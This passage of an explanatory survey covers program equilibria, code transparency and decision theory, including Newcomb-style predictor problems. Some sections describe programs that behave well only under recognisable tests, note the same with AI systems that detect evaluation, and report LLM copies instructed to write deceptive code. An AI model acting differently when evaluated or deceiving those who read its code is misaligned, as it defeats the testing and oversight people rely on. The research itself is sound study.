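The cost is a small loss against a program that always defects. With ε = 0.05, Oesterheld's program gives its cap away for nothing 5% of the time and otherwise copies the defection, for an average of

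0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95,

instead of the 1 it could have had. A player with less computing power can choose a larger ε. At 0.25 the chain averages only four runs, but the payoff against a constant defector falls to 0.75.

Rose can't gain by submitting something less cooperative. Suppose her program gives its cap with probability p when it faces Bill's, which uses ε = 0.05. Bill's program then gives its cap with probability 0.05 + 0.95p. Bill's cap is worth 3 to Rose and her own is worth 1, so on average she gets

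3 × (0.05 + 0.95p) + (1 − p) = 1.15 + 1.85p.

This is highest when p = 1, where she gets 3. Her program also can't cooperate only in simulations, because it receives the same input there as in the real game.

Simulation works even on programs too complex to prove things about, such as large neural networks. But Bill has to finish running Rose's program before his move is due. If his computer is too slow, he has to decide by some other rule.

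### More than two players

With three players, a program might have to simulate both of the others. If ε is 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new runs on average. The average grows to about 600 runs ten levels down, and the process has about a 5% chance of ever finishing.

Simulating one opponent at random would avoid this explosion, but Cooper and colleagues give an example where it doesn't work. In their example, recast with a judge and two farmers, each farmer can either give 3 to each of the three people or take 8 for herself. The judge can punish a farmer only by moving 3 from her to the other farmer. If the judge's program simulates one farmer and she takes the 8, the result doesn't show whether she started it or was retaliating against the other farmer, so the program can't determine whom to punish.

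Cooper and colleagues let every program read the same list of random numbers. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below a threshold ε. If the count is zero, it moves without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, with some numbers removed from the start of the list, so each simulated program gets a lower count. The counts must eventually reach zero, so the simulations end, and the program gets a history of moves as if everyone had been playing repeatedly. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

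These programs can be extremely slow. With three players, each extra step in the count multiplies the number of runs by four unless the programs avoid repeating simulations. At a count of 19, the average for ε = 0.05, there are about 275 billion runs. Every game ends with probability 1, but the expected running time is infinite.

Cooper and colleagues prove that without the shared list, no simulation-based program can reach some of the equilibria that Tennenholtz's programs reach by comparing texts. Exactly which ones simulation can still reach is an open question. Cooperation is still possible in games where each person's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's moves, as in the example with the judge and the farmers.

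### When simulation has a price

Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied games in which one player can pay to simulate another in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023). They show that the option to simulate can help both players if the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who might be simulated, but that it leaves both worse off in some other games.

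Simulation can help, for example, when Anna is deciding whether to lend Ben money. If she refuses, both get 0. If she lends and he repays, both get 1. If she lends and he keeps the money, he gets 2 and she loses 2. Without simulation, Ben would keep the money, so Anna refuses.

Now suppose Anna can pay 0.1 to simulate Ben's program and see what it will do before she decides whether to lend. If he were certain to repay, she would stop paying the fee, and then he would do better to cheat. In one equilibrium, he cheats 5% of the time and she simulates him half the time. Lending without simulating gives her 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85, and simulating first gives her 0.95 − 0.1, which is also 0.85. Ben gets 1 on average whether he repays or cheats. Both do better than they would without simulation.

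If the fee is c, Ben cheats with probability c/2 and Anna's payoff is 1 − 1.5c. If the fee is above two-thirds, she does better by refusing the loan. An agent with slow or expensive hardware may therefore do better to refuse a loan that a stronger agent would make. Ben loses too, because nobody can afford to check that he is honest.

### How can a stronger agent make itself predictable?

In a program game, the stronger player doesn't have to submit her most sophisticated program. If Rose can outthink Bill but wants to swap caps, she can submit a few lines of code that he can analyse or run. Doing so gives up most of her ability to surprise him, but that ability is of little use to her in the cap game, since he will keep his cap if he can't predict her.

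Critch and colleagues make a similar point about FairBot, which cooperates only when it can verify that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot defects against a program whose "spaghetti code" is too tangled to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues ask whether a population containing FairBots would evolve to reward easily verified cooperation in general, but leave the question open.

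Rose can also supply a proof. In their simplest design, the program tries every string of characters in alphabetical order. With 64 possible characters, there are about 10³⁶ strings of just 20 characters, and testing a billion a second would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. But the theorem holds whatever order the program searches in, so the program can cooperate almost at once if the right proof is the first string it tries. Rose could find the proof on her faster computer and write it in a comment in her code, where Bill's program would look first. Bill doesn't need to trust her, because his program will reject a faulty proof.

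It is still a conjecture that this would work well in practice. Critch and colleagues expect that two FairBots with a cleverer search could finish searching and cooperate on an ordinary retail computer, and they invite others to build them. They also suggest an equivalent for companies, in which each company would inspect the other's policies and staff, and both would then sign a statement, with no legal force, predicting that they will cooperate. Each company would have a policy of cooperating once it knew that the other would. This is only an analogy, because the theorem covers formal proofs.

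All these methods assume that the code a player reads is the code that will run. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial parts of their model. If Rose can show Bill one program and then run another, his proof about the first is still valid, but it doesn't tell him what the second will do.

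## How much of the code has to be visible?

Players may see much less than each other's complete code. Bill may know only who wrote Rose's program, or how closely it resembles his own. In the cap game, a short calculation shows how much he needs to know.

Suppose Rose is choosing between a program that will give her cap away and one that will keep it. Bill's program gives its cap with probability g if she chooses the giving program, and with probability k if she chooses the keeping one. His cap is worth 3 to her and her own is worth 1, so she gets 3g by giving and 3k + 1 by keeping. Giving is better for her if

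g − k > 1/3.

With full access, Bill can submit FairBot with a large search budget. If FairBot can prove that her giving program will give, then g = 1 and k = 0. With no access, his program can't respond to her choice, so g = k and she keeps her cap. Partial access is enough if her choice changes his probability of giving by more than a third.

### Programs that receive a belief

Duclaux and colleagues model partial access by giving each program a belief about the other program instead of the other program's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program on a fixed list, and it depends only on which program the other player submitted. For example, whenever Rose submits FairBot, Bill's program might receive the belief "60% FairBot, 25% CooperateBot, 15% DefectBot".

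If Bill's program receives the same belief whatever Rose submits, it learns nothing about her choice. If the same is true of Rose's program, choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the ordinary game. If each belief assigns 100% probability to the program the other player submitted, the result is the program game with full access.

Between these extremes, a program needs some way to act on an uncertain belief. Duclaux and colleagues use a vote. For each candidate program, their adapted FairBot searches for a proof that the candidate would cooperate. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates for which it found a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, which they call its caution. In the example, it finds proofs for FairBot and CooperateBot, whose probabilities add up to 85%, so it cooperates if its caution is 80% but not if it is 90%.

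Unlike the ordinary FairBot, the adapted one can cooperate with a program that defects against it. If Rose's DefectBot happens to produce the same belief as her FairBot would, a program with a caution of 80% gives its cap away and gets nothing in return.

### Undetectable deviations

A player has undetectable deviations if she can always change what her program does without changing what the other side sees. More exactly, for any program she might submit, any belief it might receive and any move, there must be a replacement program that

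- makes that move when it receives that belief;
- produces the same belief in the other player's program as the original did.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, partial access makes no difference to the outcome. The pure equilibria, in which nobody chooses at random, lead to exactly the same moves as the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the cap game, both players keep their caps. The argument is short:

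1. Suppose Bill and Rose have submitted programs from which neither can gain by switching.
2. Suppose Rose would do better against Bill's move if her program made a different move.
3. She can then submit a program that makes the better move and looks the same to Bill's program.
4. Bill's program receives the same belief as before, so it makes the same move, and Rose gains.
5. This contradicts step 1, so Rose's original move was already her best reply to Bill's. The same goes for Bill, so the two moves form a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game.

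Each player can also submit a program that always makes their move from a Nash equilibrium. Neither program's move depends on the other's code, so neither player can gain by switching programs. Mutual defection in the cap game therefore remains an equilibrium however much of each other's code the programs can read.

### Four programs and two labels

If a player has undetectable deviations, every group of programs that the observer can't tell apart must contain at least one program for each move. With four programs and two moves, the observer can therefore distinguish at most two groups. Three groups would leave two of the programs in groups of their own, and a player using either one couldn't switch moves without the observer noticing.

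Even with only two groups, whether deviations are detectable depends on which programs are in each group. Suppose each program can read only the other's label, which is red or blue. RedFriend gives its cap to red-labelled programs, and BlueFriend gives its cap to blue-labelled ones. The table shows two ways to assign the labels.

| Program | Move if it sees red | Move if it sees blue | Its label in scheme 1 | Its label in scheme 2 |
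|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Gives | Gives | Red | Red |
| DefectBot | Keeps | Keeps | Red | Blue |
| RedFriend | Gives | Keeps | Blue | Red |
| BlueFriend | Keeps | Gives | Blue | Blue |

In scheme 1, each label covers one program that always gives and one that always keeps, whatever the other player's label is. Either player can therefore switch from giving to keeping without the other detecting it, so in a pure equilibrium both keep their caps.

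If Bill and Rose both submit RedFriend in scheme 2, each program sees a red label and gives. If Rose switches to DefectBot or BlueFriend to keep her cap, her label turns blue and Bill's program keeps his cap too. She then gets 1 instead of 3, so the pair of RedFriends is an equilibrium. The labels in both schemes reveal the same amount of information about a program, but only those in scheme 2 reveal how that program will treat another with a red label.

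### Tests that a program can recognise

Duclaux and colleagues apply the same idea to black-box tests. If Bill sees only how Rose's program behaves on a set of test inputs, Rose can change its behaviour on every other input without his noticing. Tests can therefore deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real exchange.

Suppose Bill tests Rose's program on 100 inputs, which he draws at random in the same way as the input for the real exchange. If the program keeps its cap on 5% of inputs, it has only a 0.6% chance of giving the cap in all 100 tests. But if the test inputs all differ from the real one in some way, such as having no date, the program can give its cap in every test and keep it in the real exchange, and running more tests of the same kind won't reveal this.

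Oesterheld's simulating program avoids this problem because its simulations look just like the real game. Duclaux and colleagues point out that the problem also arises with AI systems that can tell when someone is evaluating them.

### How much transparency do the programs need?

To measure how cooperation depends on access, Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with eight programs. The payoffs are those of the cap game with 1 subtracted from each, which doesn't affect any player's choices. Four of the programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and CUPOD, and the other four simulate the opponent. One of these simulators, TitForTatBot, makes whatever move the opponent would make against CooperateBot.

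For each setting, they calculated all the equilibria. They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. With full access, the equilibria had mutual cooperation 100%, 61% or 0% of the time, but all 1,000 simulated populations ended in full cooperation. FairBot survived in every one, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

They then gave each program an uncertain belief about which program it was facing. The belief gave the most weight to the opponent's real program, and less weight to other programs the more they differed from it. In one version, the difference between two programs was the number of opponents against which they made different moves. In the other, it was the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, adjusted for length.

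Transparency here means the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that such a view removes. With eight equally likely programs, it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify one, so a transparency of one third is equivalent to learning the answer to one question. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Views based on behaviour | Views based on code |
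|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural views and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges, where they cycled without settling.

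These thresholds depend on the voting rule. Because every program differs from all the others, the belief always gives the highest probability to the opponent's real program. A program that assumed the most probable candidate was the real one would therefore always be right, at any transparency above zero. The table shows how much information cautious voting requires, and a program that used its belief differently could need less.

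The results also depend on the unsolved problem of how long a proof must be to show that another search will fail. The table assumes that FairBot can't find such proofs within its budget. If it can, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but cooperative equilibria also exist at some lower levels and not at others in between, so there is no single threshold.

### Seeing only how similar the programs are

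In a 2023 model by Oesterheld, Treutlein and others, each program receives a single number that measures how similar the two programs are. According to Duclaux and colleagues, the program then uses this number to set the probability of each move. The number depends on both programs, whereas a belief in Duclaux and colleagues' own model depends only on the opponent's program.

The cap game shows how such a number could support cooperation. Suppose Bill and Rose submit the same program, which gives its cap if the number indicates that the two programs are alike. If Rose switches to DefectBot, the number reveals the difference with probability q. Bill's program therefore gives its cap with probability 1 if she doesn't switch and 1 − q if she does. Switching doesn't benefit her as long as q is above one third, so a measure that misses more than half of such switches can still be enough to support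 cooperation.

False alarms raise the minimum q. If both programs see the same number, and it wrongly indicates a difference between identical programs 10% of the time, each player gets 2.8 on average when neither switches. Rose gets 4 − 3q by switching, so q now has to be above 40% for switching to leave her worse off.

A measure of similarity can work despite the extra comma that makes CliqueBot defect. But if it compares the programs' text, it may give a low score to a stronger player's program that would have cooperated, because that program works differently.

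### Agents that consist of a single number

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace programs with continuous parameters, like the adjustable numbers in a neural network. In their simplest model, each player chooses one number θ between −5 and 5, and cooperates with probability

σ(own θ + γ × other player's θ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The coupling γ is how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, the players ignore each other's numbers.

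Suppose both players start near 50% and repeatedly adjust their own number in whatever direction raises their own payoff. If Rose raises her number slightly, her probability of giving her cap rises slightly, and Bill's rises by γ times as much. Her own cap is worth 1 to her and his is worth 3, so the change raises her expected payoff if 3γ is greater than 1, which is the same threshold of one third as before. For the commonly used prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Todorov and colleagues calculate a threshold of 3/7. In their simulations of four games, players switched from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating close to the predicted threshold.

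The threshold gives only the direction in which the players first move. With those payoffs and a coupling of 0.7, well above 3/7, mutual cooperation at θ = 5 isn't an equilibrium. If one player jumped to θ = −5, she would defect 82% of the time while the other still cooperated 82% of the time, and she would gain about 1 point. With a coupling of 1.5, the same jump would cut the other player's cooperation to about 8%, so she wouldn't gain from it.

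In this model, both players can see all of each other's numbers, but to cooperate they also have to respond to them strongly enough. When the players had to learn the coupling as well, those that started with a coupling of 1.5 reached cooperation, while those that started with no coupling didn't reliably do so.

### Language models that read and write programs

A player could also ask a language model to read the opponent's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well 12 models can do this, using 239 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same players play several rounds. Each model read a strategy's code and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the strategies to get the correct answers.

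They also scrambled the names in the code so a model couldn't recognise a famous strategy by its name. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models.

| Model | Original code | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 41.5% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning first | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning first | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 85.1% | 83.8% |
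| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |

All 12 models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones probably do better. The models were less accurate on strategies that use randomness, and part of this error is unavoidable. A strategy that defects with 5% probability each round will cooperate in all ten rounds about 60% of the time, so even a perfect reader of the code would often predict its behaviour wrongly.

In the cap game, a reader doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose Bill's program gives its cap whenever a language model judges that Rose's program will give, and the model is right with probability a whether or not her program gives. Then g = a and k = 1 − a, so Rose does better by giving if a is above two thirds. Mistral Small would be accurate enough if it reasoned before answering, but not if it answered at once. This assumes the model would read Rose's code as accurately as it read the test strategies,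 but she may have written her code to mislead it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies only to maximise their score, some to maximise it cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped. Each copy wrote ten programs, one after another. From the second program on, it saw the opponent's previous code and the results so far before writing. The programs could also read the opponent's current code while they played.

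The copies played the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. Any coin earns a player 1 point, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. The copies told to deceive wrote programs meant to mislead a reader, but they didn't score much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated which types would spread in a population, the plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable.

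The programs read each other's code most in the first game and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copies settled on simple programs that respond to the opponent's earlier moves, like tit-for-tat. Cooperation in these games is therefore weak evidence that programs can cooperate by reading code, because repeated play gives them another way to cooperate.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a model, o4-mini, read the partner's code before play and write a program in reply. The new program doesn't read code while it runs, so two programs can't get stuck simulating each other. The model then revises its program using error messages and game scores, and the two sides take turns.

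They tested this on three games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In one of them, the Climbing Game, both get 11 if both choose the first action, but both lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. In one of the two roles, a player who thinks her partner will choose one of these two actions should choose the first only if she is at least about 77% sure that her partner will choose it, and the second only if she is at least 97% sure that her partner will choose that one. Otherwise, she should take the safer third action. Reading the partner's code removes this doubt, and the programs found the best outcome in all three games almost immediately.

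They did less well when they had to walk around a grid and pick up food together. Lin and colleagues report that the results varied widely and aren't yet stable. The players' interests coincide in all four tasks, so none of the tasks tests whether reading code can stop a partner from cheating.

### Did anyone test players of unequal ability?

Only the code-reading test of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner varies the predictor's ability. It compares 12 readers on a fixed set of programs, and tests some readers both with and without time to reason. But people wrote those programs, which average 76 lines, and anyone with a computer can run them in an instant. The test doesn't show how well a weak reader would do with code written by a much stronger writer.

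The games don't vary the gap in capability between the players. Kimi-K2 plays against copies of itself with different instructions, and o4-mini writes the programs for both sides. Todorov and colleagues give both players the same formula, and Duclaux and colleagues give all programs in a match the same search budget.

A gap would matter in the model of Duclaux and colleagues because a belief gives only the probability of each candidate program, and the player still has to work out what each one would do. FairBot searches for one proof when it has full access, but the adapted version runs eight searches when its belief is spread over eight programs. A weaker player may therefore need more computing power when she sees less of the code.

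## How should an agent decide when one side can predict the other?

In a standard puzzle in decision theory, one side can predict the other but can't be predicted in return. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box, which is called one-boxing, or take both. A predictor has already forecast this choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box.

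| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### What the main theories recommend

Suppose the predictor is right with probability a, whichever choice the agent makes. The average payoffs are

- one-boxing: a × $1,000,000;
- taking both: (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

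These are equal when a = 0.5005, so one-boxing has the higher conditional expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022) gives this figure. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, one-boxers get $900,000 on average and those who take both boxes get $101,000.

Evidential decision theory compares these averages, so it recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the agent can't change what is already in them. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would always advise taking both. If the opaque box is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

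In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) say that evidential and causal decision theory both tell an agent to choose the act with the best spread of outcomes, but that the causal theory holds fixed whatever the agent can't control. They think that, put this way, it is far from clear that the evidential policy is irrational.

One-boxers do end up richer, but causal theorists reply that the predictor merely rewards irrationality. Someone who takes both boxes and finds only $1,000 could not have got the million, they argue, because taking one box would have left her with nothing. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sets out this view for a version with two transparent boxes. An agent who sees the million and still leaves the $1,000 behind seems to be giving up money for nothing, yet the agents who see the million are the ones who would do this.

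Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, which evaluates a decision procedure by how much an agent using it wins. The theory treats the agent's choice as the output of a procedure, and assumes the predictor has also worked out that output, perhaps by running a copy of the procedure. If the output were "one box", the predictor would have expected that, so the agent should one-box. Updateless decision theory also recommends one-boxing, because that was the best policy before the predictor made its forecast.

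| Theory | Question the agent asks | Opaque box | Both boxes transparent, large one full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What will this act bring about, given what is already settled? | Takes both | Takes both |
| Evidential | What should I expect if I learn that I chose this? | Takes one | Takes both |
| Functional | What would follow if my decision procedure gave this answer wherever anyone worked it out? | Takes one | Takes one |
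| Updateless | Which policy looked best before I learned anything? | Takes one | Takes one |

The evidential agent changes its answer in the last column because it can already see the million, so its choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains.

Functional decision theory also has a gap, which Schwarz points out. If a program takes both boxes, "this program takes one box" is a mathematical falsehood, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate what would follow from it. They acknowledge this as the theory's main open question. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) lists reasoning from logical falsehoods, along with choosing whole policies, among the promising topics for future research. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is an ordinary possibility.

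One-boxing isn't always the right choice. Soares imagines a being who fills the opaque box without predicting the agent's choice. An agent following functional decision theory then takes both boxes, because the contents don't depend on its choice. It also defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

### Paying because of a coin that has already landed

The updateless view is more demanding in a problem called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $1,000 only if he predicts that the agent would have paid after heads.

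An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450,

while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent pays. Causal and evidential agents refuse, although both would have committed themselves to paying if someone had offered them the chance before the toss. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself, as in the study of successors.

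The coin flip can be replaced by a logical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. An agent that works out the digit first will know which side of the bet it is on. To keep the $450 policy, it has to choose before doing the calculation, or choose as if it had not done it.

### When the agent can simulate the predictor

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor usually seems more capable than the agent. Gary Drescher reversed this in a problem called "agent simulates predictor", which Vladimir Slepnev posted on the forum LessWrong in 2011. The agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole program. The predictor can't run the agent's program, but it knows the agent's design and can reason about it in general terms.

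The problem unfolds as follows:

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and finds out what the forecast is, so it knows what the opaque box contains.
2. It treats this as a settled fact. If the box is full, taking both gives $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the box is empty, taking both gives $1,000 instead of nothing.
3. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case.
4. The predictor can work out steps 1 to 3 from the agent's design without running the agent, just as a reader can.
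5. It forecasts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty.
6. The agent's simulation shows an empty box. It takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The predictor is right, and the agent knew it would be. Nobody has made a mistake about the facts.

Suppose the predictor has a million steps of computing and the agent has a trillion. A weaker agent with half a million steps can't run the predictor. It knows only that the predictor is usually right about agents like itself, so it one-boxes. The predictor has enough steps to run this agent, sees that it will one-box, and fills the box. The weaker agent gets $1,000,000. The stronger agent gets $999,000 less because it used its extra computing power to run the predictor.

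The forecast is consistent with Vinge's principle because the predictor didn't follow the agent's calculations. It only proved that the agent takes both boxes whatever its simulation shows, which is enough to determine the action in this problem.

Once the agent knows the forecast, it is effectively playing with transparent boxes, and it can follow one of four rules.

| Rule for the agent that knows the forecast | Forecasts that come true | Payoff if the forecast is correct |
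|---|---|---|
| Always take both | "Both" | $1,000 |
| Always take one | "One" | $1,000,000 |
| Take one if the box is full, both if it is empty | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Take both if the box is full, one if it is empty | Neither | – |

An agent following the last rule is the contrary agent of the diagonal argument. The second rule is the most reliable way to get the million, and an agent following it can simulate the predictor without harm. An agent loses when it lets the result of its simulation decide how many boxes to take, not because it has the computing power to run one.

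To win here, an agent would have to be updateless about logic as well as observations. The usual versions of updateless decision theory ignore only observations, which is enough for an agent to one-box when it sees the million through transparent glass. But they treat the results of calculations as known from the start, and here the agent calculates the forecast.

### The human who writes 9

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game from Slepnev in which the same weakness costs a strong predictor money against a person. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down; otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can fully simulate the human.

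The human knows little about the agent except that it predicts very well. She reasons that if she writes 9, it will foresee this and write 1, since $1 is better than nothing. So she writes 9, the agent writes 1, and she gets $9. Soares and Fallenstein find this result uncomfortable because the better predictor does worse.

Her reasoning doesn't require the agent to be infallible. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, analyses a smaller game in which each player in effect asks for $1 or $2 from a total of $3. A player who asks for $2 gets it only if the other side foresees this and asks for $1. If the other side predicts correctly with probability p, asking for $2 yields an average of 2p dollars and asking for $1 yields $1, so asking for $2 is better whenever p is above one half.

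Commenters on the post compare the game to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A rock on the accelerator beats any driver who knows that it is a rock, because only the driver can swerve. One commenter objects that a rock has nothing to lose and so can't win anything, but the comparison still shows why stubbornness is an advantage.

Another commenter notes that the human would get the same $9 by showing her number and leaving the room, so being predictable has the same effect as making a binding commitment. A third adds that the human also predicts the agent correctly, even though she can't simulate it, because she only needs to know that it will make the best reply to whatever it foresees.

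The agent could therefore defend itself by becoming known for writing 5 against everyone. Humans who understand this will write 5, and both sides get $5. If stubborn humans still write 9, they and the agent get nothing. If a share s of humans are stubborn, the agent averages $5 × (1 − s), compared with $1 if it always gives in and everyone learns to write 9. Always writing 5 is therefore better if fewer than 80% of humans are stubborn. But it works only if humans know about the policy, and the human in the story has heard only that the agent predicts well.

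### Choosing a policy early

Vladimir Nesov suggested in 2011 that an agent facing Drescher's predictor could decide quickly, using only a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor could follow its reasoning. Demski (2017) turned this idea into a procedure in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. His agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its early probabilities to choose a policy. The policy maps the probabilities the inductor assigns after running much longer to actions.

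With the numbers used above, the agent might choose its policy after 1,000 of its trillion steps. It doesn't know the forecast yet, but it may have learned from similar problems that predictors tend to expect one-boxing from agents with one-boxing policies, so it chooses to one-box. The predictor has a million steps, so it can run the agent's first 1,000 and see this choice. It fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

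The agent can sometimes do slightly better than by always one-boxing. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent can choose to one-box with 96% probability. It then gets an extra $1,000 in the 4% of cases where it takes both boxes, or $40 on average.

Policy selection also handles counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, as long as the agent chooses its policy before it can work out how the coin landed. But an agent that chooses after only ten steps may have such poor beliefs that it picks a senseless policy, while one that waits two million steps may already know the forecast and take both boxes.

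Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no rule for finding a good moment to choose the policy. His results cover only the agent's long-run behaviour, and the earlier the agent chooses its policy, the longer it takes to behave sensibly. One commenter proposed using several stages, in which the agent uses its very early beliefs to decide how it will use slightly later ones to choose the policy. Another replied that this adds protection against learning too much but gives more influence to the earliest, least sensible beliefs.

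In one of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the creator can predict that the agent will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses its policy before working out whether it exists, it will choose to plant them, but if it starts with information about itself, it already knows that it exists and has no further reason to do so.

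Demski is fairly sure that the method fails on another problem, Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as a random experiment but lets the agent cross safely at other times. The agent eventually convinces itself, by an argument that uses Löb's theorem, that crossing is bad, however early it chooses its policy. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and a commenter doubted it.

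In the demand game, an agent that chooses its policy before simulating the human still has to decide which policy to choose. It could commit to writing 9 just as well as 5. Demski expects the outcome between two such agents to change dramatically if one chooses its policy earlier than the other, and he doesn't know what the resulting games would look like.

### More computing power against stronger axioms

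Slepnev also made the result exact with a formal model of Drescher's problem, in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. The agent uses Peano Arithmetic and can search without a time limit. The predictor uses a stronger theory, ZFC set theory, which can prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound, but it can examine proofs only up to a fixed length.

The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000. If there is none, it looks for $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and it takes the first action for which it finds a proof. The argument then runs:

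1. If the predictor fills the box, the agent can confirm this by running the predictor's limited search. It proves that taking both boxes gives $1,001,000, and takes both.
2. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the agent can confirm that too. It finds no proof of a larger payoff, but it proves that taking both gives $1,000, and takes both.
3. Set theory can establish steps 1 and 2 with a short proof, so the predictor proves that the agent will take both boxes.
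4. The predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

The outcome changes if the two sides swap proof systems and search limits.

| Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peano Arithmetic, unlimited search | Set theory, limited search | Agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 |
| Set theory, limited search | Peano Arithmetic, unlimited search | Agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000 |

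In the second row, the agent can't run the predictor's unlimited search, but it can prove that the predictor will find a proof of one-boxing exactly when the agent one-boxes. It can therefore prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and it can't prove that anything leads to more, so it one-boxes. The predictor runs the agent to the end, sees this and fills the box.

The stronger agent in the model is an exact program, so a careless description of its reasoning cannot explain why it loses the money. The model also shows that it helps an agent to have a reason to trust that the forecast will match its choice.

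The losing agent is arguably right to take both boxes, since Peano Arithmetic can't prove that the predictor's proof system is consistent and so gives the agent no reason to trust the forecast. But stronger axioms wouldn't protect a more realistic agent. Demski points out that a logical inductor with enough computing power learns to trust stronger proof systems, so the side with more computing power also ends up with the stronger logic, and the original problem returns.

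### Is the problem unfair?

Some people think an agent shouldn't have to do well on Drescher's problem. LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, *Agent Simulates Predictor*, includes one in which Chris Leong asks whether the problem is "fair". In a fair problem, only outward behaviour affects the payoff, as in the fair world that Demski and colleagues assume.

By that standard, the charge is correct. Suppose two agents both one-box, but one decides in 1,000 steps and the other needs a trillion steps, which the predictor can't follow. The predictor may fill the box for the first agent and leave it empty for the second, even though they behave identically and differ only in their reasoning.

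In an extreme case of unfairness, a being pays only agents that choose an option because it comes first alphabetically. An agent that chooses by expected payoff can't win this money without changing how it chooses. Drescher's predictor, by contrast, tries to forecast the action and looks at the reasoning only because it has no better evidence. An agent can satisfy it by deciding for ordinary reasons, provided the reasoning is short enough for the predictor to follow.

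Calling the problem unfair also doesn't solve it. Anyone predicting a more capable agent will understand only some of the ways it could reach a decision. If the agent wants something that depends on the prediction, it has to take the predictor's limits into account, just as Rose submits a simple program when she wants Bill to swap caps.

An agent that meets the same predictor repeatedly might notice that the box is full whenever it one-boxes without running any computationally demanding program, and learn to do so. This works less well if the agent cares mostly about the first few rounds, because it is still learning then. If it knows which round is the last, it also has a reason to take both boxes in that round. The predictor can foresee this and leave the last box empty, which removes the agent's reason to one-box in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

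### Commitment races

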